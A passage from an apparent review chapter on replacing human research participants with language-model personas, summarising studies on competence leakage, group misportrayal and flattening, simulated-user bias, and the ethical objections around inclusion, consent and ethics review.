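A researcher can give a model a persona when it reads charts too well or its simulated riders all sound alike. A skill persona describes what someone knows or can do, such as "You rarely see charts." An identity persona gives facts such as age, gender, race, disability or country. The transit agency might want both, because its riders differ in chart-reading skill and background.

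### Playing a poor chart reader

In *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, Swaroop Panda wrote three personas for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with low, medium and high chart literacy. The low-literacy persona was someone who could follow a very simple bar chart, struggled with most other types and sometimes picked an answer because part of the chart stood out. The medium persona saw charts in the news, and the high persona used them at work. Claude answered the 53 VLAT questions ten times as each persona and ten times without one, using either the original chart or a text description that included the data. It also rated the beauty of three charts from 1 to 7.

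| | Low | Medium | High | No persona | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAT, from images | 75% | 73% | 75% | 69% | 65% |
| VLAT, from text | 98% | 97% | 97% | 97% | – |
| Stacked bar charts, images and text combined | 91% | 60% | 67% | 60% | 50% |
| Beauty of a beamtree | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Beauty of a star tree | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Beauty of a sunburst | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

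The low-literacy persona scored as well as the high-literacy one. Panda defined low literacy as the score range of roughly the weakest sixth of human test-takers, who got at most about half the questions right. A faithful low-literacy persona would therefore have scored 50% or less from images, but this one scored 75%. It did much better than the high-literacy persona on stacked bar charts, which the prompt implied it would find hard.

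To be useful in a design study, the personas would also have to differ most on the questions that best separate strong from weak human readers. For each question, Panda compared how much more accurate the high persona was than the low persona with how well the question separates human readers. The correlation was −0.08 with images and −0.15 with text. With only 53 questions, the −0.08 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.34 to 0.19, which rules out a strong positive correlation but not a weak one.

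Adding a persona also made Claude's answers less useful for predicting which questions people find hard. With images, its ranking of the questions by difficulty correlated with people's at 0.44 without a persona and at 0.23 to 0.31 with one. Every persona also made the distribution of its answers across the options less like people's.

The beauty ratings were more encouraging. All three personas ranked the charts in the same order as people had, while Claude without a persona put the star tree above the sunburst. But a random ranking of three charts would match people's one time in six, and the personas' ratings were 0.6 to 1.4 points higher than people's. The low-literacy persona also liked the beamtree more than the high-literacy persona did, but Panda had no human ratings split by chart literacy to compare this with.

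The study used a single model and only ten answers per question. Its summaries of other research are also worth checking. Hämäläinen's study was about video games as art, but Panda describes it as a test of patterns from classic HCI studies, including design preferences, and lists the wrong co-authors. These mistakes don't affect the VLAT results.

### Doing badly on request

Other skill personas have failed in the same way. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), five models played Norwegian fifth-graders and answered 96% to 97% of the questions correctly, while real pupils averaged 69%.

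Personas have lowered models' scores in mathematics, so Panda's conclusion that a persona cannot make a model perform below its own competence is too general. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025), most models became noticeably less accurate when they played a low-performing student, and some, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, dropped substantially. Including an example in the prompt weakened the effect in most models, whether or not the example's answer was correct. As with random mistakes, a lower score alone does not make a model useful for comparing designs.

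*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) had models judge how difficult test questions were while playing weak, average or good students. Playing a weak student made GPT-4.1 much better at identifying hard questions. Its F1 score, which falls when a model misses hard questions or wrongly labels others as hard, rose from 0.189 to 0.575. But most models became worse at identifying easy questions, so the weak persona may simply have made them call more questions hard. GPT-4.1 playing a good student had the highest overall accuracy.

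*StudentSim* (2026) attributes these failures to a model's original training, which teaches it to write plausible text, not to work out how someone with a particular gap in their knowledge would behave. A prompt can describe the gap, but the model has had little training in predicting the mistakes that follow from it.

### Knowledge the persona should not have

Competence leakage is a model's use of knowledge or skill that its assigned persona should lack. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied it in simulated pupils that teachers use to practice asking questions. One of these pupils, Raphael, is a third-grader who has not learned to borrow in subtraction. In every column he takes the smaller digit from the larger one, so for the three-digit numbers *abc* − *def* he writes

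|*a* − *d*|, |*b* − *e*|, |*c* − *f*|.

This gives him 351 for 325 − 74, when the correct answer is 251.

A teacher asked Raphael, a pupil simulated by a language model, how many apples would be left if someone took 30 from 325. Raphael was supposed to subtract the smaller digit from the larger one each time and answer 315, but the model gave the correct answer, 295. Xu and colleagues call this knowledge leakage. They call it metacognition leakage when the pupil notices an error he should not be able to see, or learns something the profile says he does not learn. In one conversation, for example, Raphael explained his own subtraction error.

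The researchers examined 3,339 pupil utterances from 130 conversations, in which human raters had marked 488 violations of the pupils' profiles. The researchers had chosen only conversations with at least one violation, so the data do not show how often simulated pupils leak in general. Knowledge leakage made up 67% of the violations in the subtraction task, 55% in a science task about identifying a powder, and 37% in a first-grade addition task. Metacognition leakage made up 8% to 12%.

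Xu and colleagues describe excess competence as the main problem in all three tasks, but it accounts for at most 44% of the violations in the addition task. The other violations included simulated pupils failing at things their profiles said they could do, so a simulated novice can show both too much and too little ability in the same conversation.

The researchers then took cases of leakage from the subtraction and science tasks and put the teacher's question from each case to several models again. They asked it alone, after a transcript of the conversation so far, after a turn-by-turn replay of that conversation, or after a new conversation in which the model gave its own earlier answers. GPT-5.3, which had originally played both pupils, leaked again in 62% of subtraction trials when the question stood alone and in 70% to 90% when it followed a conversation. In the science task, the rates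 were 22% alone and 33% to 47% after a conversation.

The choice of cases somewhat biases the test toward this result, because GPT-5.3 had already leaked in these conversations and was likely to leak again when they were replayed. But leak rates were also higher in the new conversations, and most other models showed the same pattern. A researcher who checks a persona with separate questions could therefore approve one that fails in an interview, where each question builds on earlier answers.

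More capable models generally leaked less, although the choice of cases may have favored the models that had not produced the original leaks. Letting GPT-5.5 reason at length reduced leakage slightly when the question stood alone but increased it in conversations.

### Personas that deny knowing a product

Leakage is harder to detect in a rating than in a sum, because a rating has no correct answer. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by pairing each real item with an invented one, such as psyllium husk, a food supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". A persona that has heard of neither should rate them about the same.

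The study used 145,560 ratings from five OpenAI and Google models, covering 178 obscure supplements, skincare ingredients, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organizations. The known facts were favorable for 88 of these items and unfavorable for the other 90. In the main test, each persona was told that it had never heard of the item. In a separate check, personas given this instruction answered 192 questions about 24 real items and never claimed to know one.

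The personas' ratings, however, averaged 0.32 points higher for the favorable items than for those items' twins, on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap was positive for all five models, and 72 of the 88 items scored above their twins. The true difference between the two bus charts in the earlier example was half a point, so a bias of this size could hide or exaggerate much of a design's effect.

For the unfavorable items, the average gap was close to zero, but only because two patterns canceled out. When the question was how safe a household chemical was, personas rated the real product 0.57 points *below* its twin. When the question was whether they would buy from a company, they rated the real company 0.63 points *above* its twin, despite its bad record. Lee and colleagues separate the two patterns with

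*F* = (*d*₊ + *d*₋) / 2 and *S* = (*d*₊ − *d*₋) / 2,

where *d*₊ and *d*₋ are the gaps for favorable and unfavorable items. *F* estimates the effect of an item simply being real or familiar, and *S* estimates the effect of what the model knows about it.

For household chemicals, *d*₊ is 0.285 and *d*₋ is −0.565, so *F* is −0.14 and *S* is 0.43. The ratings mostly followed the facts. For brands, *F* is 0.57 and *S* is −0.06, so a real name seems to have mattered more than a good reputation. This reading assumes that familiarity helps good and bad items equally and that good and bad facts have equally strong effects.

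Lee and colleagues also asked the personas whether they knew an item and discarded the ratings of those who said yes. The gap for favorable items remained, at 0.39 when the question came before the rating and 0.47 when it came after. A persona's statement that it doesn't know a product is therefore poor evidence that the model's knowledge of the product didn't affect the rating. In design research comparing an established app with a prototype, for example, a simulated newcomer may favor the established app because it appears in the model's training data.

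The study's main weakness is that it included no people. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk may still trust it more than "Psyllyer humb", because "husk" is a word and suggests a plant. Part of the gap could therefore be the kind of guess a person would make from the name. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding invented twins to a questionnaire as a check on the model, not as a substitute for human data.

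Further training may reduce leakage more than a better prompt would. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarizes research on simulated students in which prompts worked poorly and extra training worked better, but still had limits. To train a model, the agency would need data such as records of the mistakes its riders make, which come from studies with people.

### Hearing about a group or hearing from it

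Identity personas may also fail because a model may have learned what others say about a group rather than what its members say. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested this with 3,200 people and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, 100 members answered for themselves, and 100 people outside the group answered as they imagined a member would. Llama 2, Wizard Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each gave 100 answers as a member of the group.

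Some questions were about what it was like to have that identity in America, and others were about political opinions. Participants also did tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive. The researchers used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured whether the model's answers were closer to members' answers or to outsiders' imitations. They repeated the comparison with five other measures, which gave 24 results for each identity on the first question (six measures for each of four models).

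When asked what life was like, the models gave answers significantly closer to the imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 of 24 results for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the same pattern remained for people with impaired vision and non-binary people, and also appeared for women and Generation Z. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, mentioned that it could not fully see the crowds at the border. The researchers found no such pattern in the judgments of messages, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

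Wang and colleagues call this misportrayal and trace it to the training text. Few people state their race or gender when they write about health care or buses, so a model cannot link most of what they write to their identity. The phrase "a blind person" may well come from a sighted writer. White Americans seldom mention being White, so much of the text that describes someone as White may come from other people. A prompt that names an identity therefore leads the model to text about the group, even if the training data also include plenty that its members wrote.

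These results warrant caution for two reasons. For many identities, members and outsiders gave similar answers, so it means little that a model's answers were closer to one group's than the other's. Some participants also seem to have used a language model. One of the researchers judged that six of the 100 outsiders who wrote about being non-binary had done so, compared with two of the 100 members. A few such answers could bias a measure based on the closest human match, although measures that average over all the answers are less vulnerable.

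### Why group members sound alike

Flattening is the portrayal of a group as more uniform than it is. Wang and colleagues found it in all four models, for every question and on nearly every measure. When they sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Models playing non-binary people often produced complaints that others ignored their pronouns, while the real participants described more varied situations. One participant, for example, was transmasculine and used both "he" and "they".

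The researchers blame the training objective, which they say rewards the most likely answer. But that cannot be the full explanation. Language models learn by minimizing cross-entropy,

*H* = −Σ *q*(*x*) log *p*(*x*),

where *q*(*x*) is how often the text *x* comes next in the training data and *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives it. This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so a model that learned perfectly would reproduce the full variety of its training text. All four models had received further training to answer as assistants, which may have narrowed their answers. Even perfect learning would not solve the first problem, however, because the variety in text that mentions a group is not the variety among its members.

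The researchers tried three remedies. The first replaced a label such as "a Black man" with a name, such as Darnell Pierre, because authors' names appear with their writing more often than their race does. This usually brought the answers for Black men and women closer to those of real Black men and women, though a gap remained, and it helped less for White men and women. It also cannot work for identities that names do not reveal, such as impaired vision.

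The second remedy was to raise the temperature. At 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, yet its answers were more varied than people's on only one measure, which counts unusual words and phrases.

The third remedy was for researchers who want a wide range of reactions rather than an accurate picture of a group. Random personas with details such as a cat named George and a favorite meal produced the widest range in three of the four models. In the fourth, star signs and personality types did well. A team looking for unexpected reactions in a pilot therefore does not need a "Black woman" persona, which GPT-4 sometimes played with openings such as "Hey sis". The varied answers may still be unrealistic.

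These four models date from 2023, but newer research has found similar problems. *Mitigating identity essentialism in LLM agents with longitudinal life trajectories* (2026) reports that simulated people with fixed profiles differed more between demographic groups, and less within them, than real people did. This makes group differences look more certain than they are. The researchers gave each simulated person a history of life events and trained a small add-on to the model for each one. This made the answers more varied and closer to real people's in tests with data from Understanding Society, a long-running British household survey. The method requires years of records about real individuals, so it is of little use for simulating people nobody has studied.

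### Age and gender differences in reactions to videos

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an identity persona can create a false difference in one place and hide a real one in another. In the study, 673 American adults each watched two short Instagram videos and rated them on 17 scales, such as boring to exciting. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni received the same videos along with each participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, income and appetite for new experiences, then predicted that person's ratings.

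Younger and older people did not differ significantly in how strongly they reacted, but both models gave younger viewers higher ratings. Women reacted more strongly than men, but this difference was smaller in both models' ratings. A video producer who relied on either model could tailor videos to an age difference that the study did not find in people and underestimate the difference between women and men.

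The models' predictions also agreed poorly with individual ratings. Both models scored 0.14 on a measure of agreement where 1 would mean identical ratings. Pairs of real viewers who had matching profiles and had seen the same video scored 0.29. Since viewers with the same profile often disagreed, a simulation based only on that profile could not be expected to match individuals closely.

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether the models were using the profiles by shuffling them, so that each prediction used another participant's details. Gemini's agreement with people fell from 0.14 to 0.02, which suggests that the profiles affected its predictions. Qwen's agreement fell only to 0.12, so its personas had made almost no difference, much like the 24 profiles Shao's team gave GPT-4V.

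The profiles contained a little useful information. In a separate statistical model, adding them to measurements of the videos explained another 2.6% of the variation in people's ratings. Even a fully accurate identity persona can be little help in predicting how one person will react to one video. If a model's answers change a lot with the persona, the model may be giving identity too much weight.

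Including three real participants' ratings of other videos in the prompt helped most, raising agreement to 0.23 for Gemini and 0.19 for Qwen, still below the human figure. Having the models reason step by step about how the person would react did not help Qwen and lowered Gemini's agreement to 0.07. The researchers suggest that people judge such videos quickly and by feeling, while step-by-step reasoning pushes a model toward analysis.

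### Whom the default user resembles

A simulated user without an identity persona is not neutral either. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 online shopping tasks from τ-bench, the customer service benchmark described earlier. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American English. GPT-4o played both the service agent and the simulated customer, and its instructions did not specify the customer's identity.

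The agent completed 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American English. The gap was still statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. With simulated customers, the agent completed 50% of tasks, which is close to its rate with Standard American English speakers but about 11 points above its rate with African American English speakers. A company that tested the agent only on simulated customers would not see that it served African American English speakers worse.

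Matching averages can hide errors on particular tasks, so the researchers also sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and calculated

*E* = Σ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ|,

where *h*ᵢ and *m*ᵢ are the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers at level *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. This calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. Outside the United States, the researchers recruited only people aged 18 to 34, so the table compares that age group. Its last column shows what happened when they gave the simulated customer a typical first name and a city from the country.

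| Participants aged 18–34 | Agent's success | Calibration error | Change with a name and city |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 | not tested |
| US, African American English | 41.0% | 18.9 | not tested |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 | −7.9 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 | +8.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 | +0.5 |

Simulated customers matched speakers of African American English and Indian participants least closely. The measured errors are probably too large, because the researchers set the difficulty levels using only five simulated runs of each task. A task that failed in all five runs counts as having a 0% success rate, although it might succeed in a sixth. This problem affects every group, so it does not easily explain why some errors are larger than others. But the American groups differed in race as well as dialect, and the study cannot separate the effects of the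 two.

The identity persona reduced the error for India, barely changed it for Nigeria and increased it for Kenya. With so few tasks, some of these changes may be due to chance. The researchers saw no obvious difference in how the simulated customers from the three countries wrote, so it is unclear what the names and cities changed.

Seshadri and colleagues also tried changing the simulated customer's behavior instead of its identity. Simulated customers had used polite expressions in 39% of their messages, about twice as often as people did, so the researchers told them to use such expressions only once or twice per conversation. The instruction reduced the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English, 6.2 for Indian participants and 4.2 for Kenyans, but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English and 1.0 for Nigerians.

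## What are the ethical objections to replacing participants?

Some objections to simulated participants concern errors that a better model might correct, such as personas that make a group seem more uniform than it is. Others concern the people whom researchers no longer ask, who would still be left out if the model improved. Imagining a perfect model helps show which objections depend on error. Its answers in any study would match those of the people it stood for, including their disagreements, digressions and refusals.

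Current models predict people's answers imperfectly. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted 72.8% of 1,052 Americans' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, when given transcripts of two-hour interviews and each person's answers to other questions. People who took the survey again two weeks later repeated 79.5% of their own answers, so that is a more realistic target than 100%. Given only demographic facts, the model was right 60.4% of the time, about as often as if it had always picked the most common answer (59.3%). The gap between 72.8% and 79.5% is small enough that it is worth asking which objections to replacing participants would remain if models closed it.

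### What replacement is meant to achieve

Agnew and colleagues reviewed 13 papers and technical reports, and three commercial products, that tested or offered models in place of human participants. They started with eight sources that had attracted attention and followed citations to find the rest. They judged ten of the 16 to be in favor of replacement, five mixed and one critical. Fourteen cited speed or scale as a reason to replace participants, eight cited lower cost, eight cited more diverse data and six cited protecting participants from harm.

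These counts cover only a set of prominent early proposals. Four of the 16 were about AI development, where the people being replaced would mostly label text or judge a model's output, like the crowdworkers in the study by Ziems and colleagues.

Agnew and colleagues separate practical obstacles from what they call intrinsic challenges. The practical obstacles are that models invent facts, reflect the attitudes of the time when they were trained, represent some groups' opinions poorly, and cannot easily supply measures such as reaction time or pupil size. They concede that better models may overcome all of these.

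Some critics argue that replacing participants would still conflict with three values. Representation means bringing people's needs and perspectives into a project and responding to them. Inclusion means giving those people power over the project. Understanding depends on a researcher's ability to see a situation as the participant does.

### Taking part as a form of influence

The argument about representation and inclusion comes from public planning. In a 1969 article, Sherry Arnstein described citizen participation as a redistribution of power to people whom political and economic decisions had excluded. Attending a meeting is not enough if nothing said there can change the outcome. Participatory design applies a similar idea to technology. The people a design will affect help decide what it should do, instead of only reacting to a version someone else has made.

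In an ordinary user study, a transit agency designing a page about passenger numbers might ask riders which route lost the most passengers. If it invited riders to help plan the page, they might say they have no use for passenger numbers and want to know which buses run late, or ask whether the agency is collecting the numbers to justify cutting a route. Agnew and colleagues point out that participants can withhold their data, leave, complain, or report unethical conduct to a regulator or journalist. Simulated riders cannot do these things on real riders' behalf.

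In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) draw on participatory design's distinction between a subject, whom researchers observe and model, and a participant, whose knowledge and priorities shape the work. They want communities to help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone simulates those communities. Asking people to comment on finished results would not meet this standard.

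A perfect simulated rider might also bring up the late buses. The agency would have the same information, but it could ignore the request without any real rider knowing about it. Similarly, few people would accept an opinion poll in place of an election, even if it predicted every result, because voting also gives people power over those who govern them. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) adds that some benefits come from the process itself. At a public hearing, for example, people learn to make a claim in front of others who can answer back.

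The inclusion objection therefore applies even if a model simulates participants perfectly, but its force depends on how much influence participants had to begin with. Most online chart studies give them almost none. Someone who answers ten questions on Prolific doesn't choose the charts or decide which one an agency will publish, so replacing them would take away little power. Agnew and colleagues note that several traditions within HCI reject treating participants mainly as sources of data. That is a reason to change how researchers run studies, and it applies to ordinary online studies nearly as much as to simulated ones. The inclusion objection is much stronger when a public body, an employer or a hospital is making a decision about people who cannot easily go elsewhere.

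Greater accuracy can even increase the harm, because a more accurate simulation also works better for harmful purposes. Luo and colleagues give the example of simulating a country's immigrants, which could help a government design better services or find the enforcement strategy that excludes the most people. Similarly, a transit agency could simulate riders' reactions to 50 versions of a service cut and choose the one they would protest least.

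*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is "representational authority" rather than simulation itself. If a system predicts that a community would accept a policy, officials may treat the prediction as the community's agreement. They may also prefer a simulation because real participation is slower, costs more and meets more resistance.

### People whom small studies already leave out

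Supporters can reply that replacing participants takes no influence away from people who never had any. For example, most participants in the cognitive walkthrough by Zhong and colleagues were young adults, and a simulated 70-year-old might have reminded the designers of older users they had overlooked.

Agnew and colleagues argue that simulating marginalized people to remedy their exclusion further devalues their work and experience. Simulation could also make the exclusion look resolved. A transit agency with 60 simulated riders, ten of them blind, may feel less need to find a real blind rider.

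In *The Use of Large Language Models in HCI*, Salminen, Amin and colleagues (2025) tentatively accept synthetic users for well-known products with well-known requirements and fairly similar users. They advise against using synthetic users to represent marginalized people or to study new products whose uses are hard to predict. Their concern is error, since they argue that a model can only repeat patterns from its training data. Their advice rules out the cases where supporters have the highest hopes for synthetic users.

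A perfect model would strengthen the supporters' reply. The agency could build a page that suited riders it had never met. Those riders would still have no say, but a readable page may matter more than that to someone who cannot read the current one. Agnew and colleagues accept that some communities may want to give up their role in a project, but they want researchers to ask them first.

### Can a researcher trade places with a model?

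The argument about understanding starts with a user who compares two websites in a laboratory and chooses 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researcher takes this as a preference for the first site, partly because the researcher would have meant that by choosing 2 in the user's place. Agnew and colleagues call this assumption "the possibility of trading places".

They then imagine that an alien appears in the laboratory and nudges the mouse, so the computer records another 2. The researcher could not count this as a preference, because there would be no reason to think that the alien has preferences or that a preference led it to nudge the mouse. A language model is less foreign than an alien because it has learned from human writing, but they think a researcher's ability to trade places with it is still very limited.

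Agnew and colleagues think that better performance cannot solve this problem. That seems right for an interview about what an experience is like, because the model has not had the experience, but it seems wrong for a prediction. If a model had a proven record of forecasting how many riders misread a chart, the agency would not need to assume anything about the model's inner life. The agency would be drawing a conclusion about the riders, with whom it can trade places. For predictions, then, the objection can be met with evidence that the model is accurate, which has to come from people.

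### Nineteen researchers interview a model

In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of what interviewers think they would lose. They recruited 19 researchers in the United States with experience in qualitative research, which uses methods such as interviews to understand people's lives in depth. Each researcher brought a transcript from a recent project and tried to recreate the interview with GPT-4 Turbo. They wrote personas, questioned the model for 30 to 45 minutes, and compared its answers with what real people had told them. In total, they tried 44 personas over 179 exchanges.

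Most of the researchers were skeptical at first and were surprised. Henri (all names are pseudonyms), who had interviewed older adults, noticed that the model also described how little control people in care homes have over their routines. Amir was "impressed with the level of detail."

They became less impressed as they asked more questions. Mario complained that the answers had detail but no depth. Cameron, who had studied students admitted to elite universities, tried one persona of a low-income Latina student from Texas and another with no specified background. The student with no specified background had plenty of resources and a supportive family. The answers for the Latina student focused on what her community lacked and overlooked its strengths. Cameron said such thorough answers could convince researchers that they didn't need to recruit anyone.

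Kapania and colleagues sorted the complaints into six limitations. The last column of the table applies the perfect-model test to each one.

| Limitation | Example from the interviews | Would a perfect model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The model mentioned an "unsafe neighborhood" but gave none of the details Sophia needed to study gig workers' safety | Yes |
| Unclear viewpoint | Elliot found a worker's opinions mixed with management's | Yes |
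| The researcher's own influence | Sophia objected that the researcher dictates who will be interviewed | Partly: the answers could surprise the researcher, who would still choose whom to simulate |
| Erasure of communities | Laila saw the model caricature Black video creators | It would remove the caricature, but the creators would still be absent |
| Loss of consent and agency | Some drivers told Daria that her premise was wrong, while the model went along with it | It would disagree when people would, but nobody would have agreed to take part |
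| Lower standing for qualitative research | Sophia feared that interviews would look like something a computer can do faster | No, it would probably make this worse |

Most of the examples are errors in the simulation, but the concern about agency applies even to an accurate one. Sophia once asked a gig worker about a subject the worker was reluctant to discuss, and she respected that reluctance. A perfect simulated worker would be reluctant too, but the researcher could rerun the interview with different wording until it produced an answer, with nobody there to object. Some people also want to be interviewed. Nico's students were unhappy with remote teaching during the pandemic and saw the interview as a chance to complain, which even a perfect simulation of their complaints would not have given them.

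The worry about the standing of qualitative research is partly self-interest, but it also involves obligations to communities. Yue, who works with d/Deaf people, feared that replacing their accounts would damage their already fragile trust in researchers. Other interviewees stay in touch with artists, drivers and union members long after a project ends, and a study that recruits no one cannot start such relationships.

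Hoda Heidari, one of Kapania's co-authors, makes a stronger claim in Carnegie Mellon University's *Can Generative AI Replace Humans in Qualitative Research Studies?* She argues that people contribute nuances no model could supply, "no matter how good the technology is." This amounts to predicting that a perfect model is impossible, which a study of one 2024 model with simple personas cannot establish.

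The researchers also knew that they were questioning a model, and most of them worked at universities. More importantly, the study asked researchers what participants would lose, but did not ask the drivers, students or care home residents whether they would mind being simulated. They might disagree with the researchers.

### The surrogate effect

Kapania and colleagues interpret their findings using the "surrogate effect", an idea from Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora's 2019 book *Surrogate Humanity*. The effect occurs when a stand-in displaces people and is taken to speak for them. Elliot, for example, studies what workers think about software that manages them. In Elliot's interview, many of the benefits the simulated worker described were ones that managers believe in but workers don't necessarily experience. A company that consulted this "worker" would get management's own arguments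 back, apparently with the workers' support.

A perfect model would keep the two viewpoints apart, so the simulated worker would no longer mislead the company. But it would still displace real workers, who would have no chance to question the company's plans, ask for something in return or hold a manager to a promise. Nikita similarly feared that legislators would deal with trans people's views only after technology had distorted them. Removing the distortion would give the legislators better information, but trans people would still have no chance to speak to them.

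Another objection concerns hidden labor. Atanasoski and Vora argue that technology companies disguise human work as the work of machines. Kapania and colleagues apply this argument to the people who label data, moderate content and correct models' mistakes, often for low pay. On this view, a simulated study still uses human labor, but it relies less on participants whom the researcher recruits and pays and more on workers whom the researcher never meets. The objection would still apply even if a model simulated participants perfectly, as long as building it took the same kind of work.

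Replacing participants with language models resembles an older practice in which designers try to imagine themselves in a disabled person's situation. Disability scholars have long criticized the results as unrealistic and reductive. Kapania and colleagues prefer the principle "nothing about us without us", under which designers should involve the people concerned and answer to them. Even if designers imagined disability accurately, they would not meet this principle without involving disabled people and answering to them.

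### Consent to being simulated

Simulated participants cannot give or refuse consent, but real people can, including those whose writing trained the model. Kapania and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI made deals in 2024 for access to Reddit posts, which users had written for other readers. They also cite a survey in which many Twitter users thought that researchers should not use tweets without permission. OpenAI maintains that training on public material is fair use, but training can be lawful without the writers' consent. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) adds that traditional ethics review has no way to deal with this question.

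Even a perfect model would have learned from people who had not consented. But this objection applies to every use of such a model, including correcting the spelling in the transit agency's questionnaire. Someone who accepts that use needs a further reason to reject simulated participants. One such reason, from Kapania and colleagues, is that a simulated interview could expose what members of a community had discussed among themselves, such as the tactics workers use to resist an employer, and a more accurate model would expose more.

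The other group consists of people whose interviews or records a researcher uses to build a persona. The researcher knows who these people are, so asking for their consent is practical. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes a study in which people helped create AI agents that represented their preferences. The information they received listed misrepresentation by the AI as a risk. They then read 16 consent statements, which said that they had a month to withdraw and that their data would be deleted if they did. According to the study's full title, taking part may lead people to trust such agents too much, so even careful consent does not guarantee that they will judge the agents well.

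People who agree to the use of their data have also not necessarily agreed to be simulated. Bonagiri and colleagues give the example of Diego, an invented patient whose clinic uses his therapy transcripts and phone data to simulate how he would react to different treatments. If Diego says that involving his family would be harmful and the model predicts otherwise, the clinic has to choose between his statement and the prediction. Bonagiri and colleagues recommend asking for separate permission to collect data, build the model, run simulations and share the results. For the transit agency, a rider's consent to a one-hour interview about charts would not cover using a digital twin of that rider to answer questions about fare increases for years.

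Permission at the start may not be enough either. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that the people in earlier simulations could not see, correct or penalize the systems that represented them. Unlike the objection about training data, these concerns do not rule out a simulated study, because a team can meet them by asking people first and letting them inspect and withdraw their twins.

### Ethics review when nobody takes part

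In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) reviews university research on people and can require consent, data protection and other safeguards. The online textbook Rethinking Clinical Trials defines a human subject as an identifiable living person who receives an intervention under study or whose identified data the study uses, a definition that excludes a persona a researcher has made up.

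Salminen and colleagues list not needing IRB approval as an advantage of synthetic users, along with less work on consent forms and privacy rules. These requirements were meant to protect research participants, but they also give teams a reason to avoid recruiting people.

A simulation that draws on real individuals may need ethics review. UW-La Crosse advises its researchers that testing an AI tool on potentially identifiable private data may count as human-subjects research. For *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Columbia University's IRB approved both the studies with people and the creation of their digital twins. In contrast, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared a model with archived answers from a housing survey and recruited no one.

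A study without participants can still harm the people its conclusions affect. Not requiring ethics review for such a study makes sense if the only purpose of review is to protect participants. Emory University (2026) tells researchers that a problem with AI concerns the IRB when it affects human subjects and could change what the board requires or decides. If a biased simulation leads the transit agency to publish an unreadable chart, it affects thousands of riders who were not subjects in the study.

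Much of this gap predates language models. US rules define research as work meant to produce generalizable knowledge, so the agency's test of its own charts might not need review even if it used real riders. Bonagiri and colleagues observe that employers, platforms and clinics may simulate people as part of their normal business, which nobody classifies as research. They propose independent review in proportion to the risk, whether or not the project counts as research. A perfect model would prevent harm from wrong conclusions, but reviewers would still have to check that the people behind any digital twins had agreed and that the organization was not using accurate predictions against them.

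### Lost pay and avoided harm

Participants also lose income when a model takes their place. *AI Automatons* (2025) lists lost opportunities and livelihoods among the consequences of simulating someone's role, though its example is newscasters, not study participants. Agnew and colleagues found four proposals that presented relying less on human labor as a benefit, and one that estimated a model's labels to be thirty times cheaper than labels bought on Mechanical Turk.

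None of these sources measured how much income participants would lose. Payments in single studies are small. Shrestha and colleagues paid $10 an hour, and Kapania and colleagues gave each researcher a $45 gift card for up to 90 minutes. But the loss could add up for people who take part in many studies. It would be larger if models were perfect substitutes, because researchers would have no scientific reason to keep recruiting. Still, lost pay is a weak argument that replacement is wrong, and a better argument for helping people who depend on the money. The purpose of a study is to answer a question, and it would be odd to keep asking people to do unnecessary tasks so that they could be paid.

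Replacing participants can also spare people harm. In one proposal reviewed by Agnew and colleagues, Aher's team suggested using simulated people to study what to say to someone who is suicidal. The reviewers concede that the practical faults of current models defeat the other three reasons for replacement but not this one.

Matt Hodgkinson, a council member of the Committee on Publication Ethics, disagrees. In Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?*, he calls the idea "so incredibly risky" because a model's answers could differ from those of suicidal people and lead to bad treatments. This objection depends on the model's answers being wrong. If a model matched people's answers perfectly, refusing to use it here would put vulnerable people at risk for no benefit. Current models are hard to check here because there may be no human results to compare them with.

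A safer way to check simulated answers is to show them to the community and ask whether they seem accurate. Kapania and colleagues recommend this validation but warn that it takes time and that people can find it distressing to read a false or trivial version of their own lives. It would therefore bring back some of the burden that simulation was supposed to remove.

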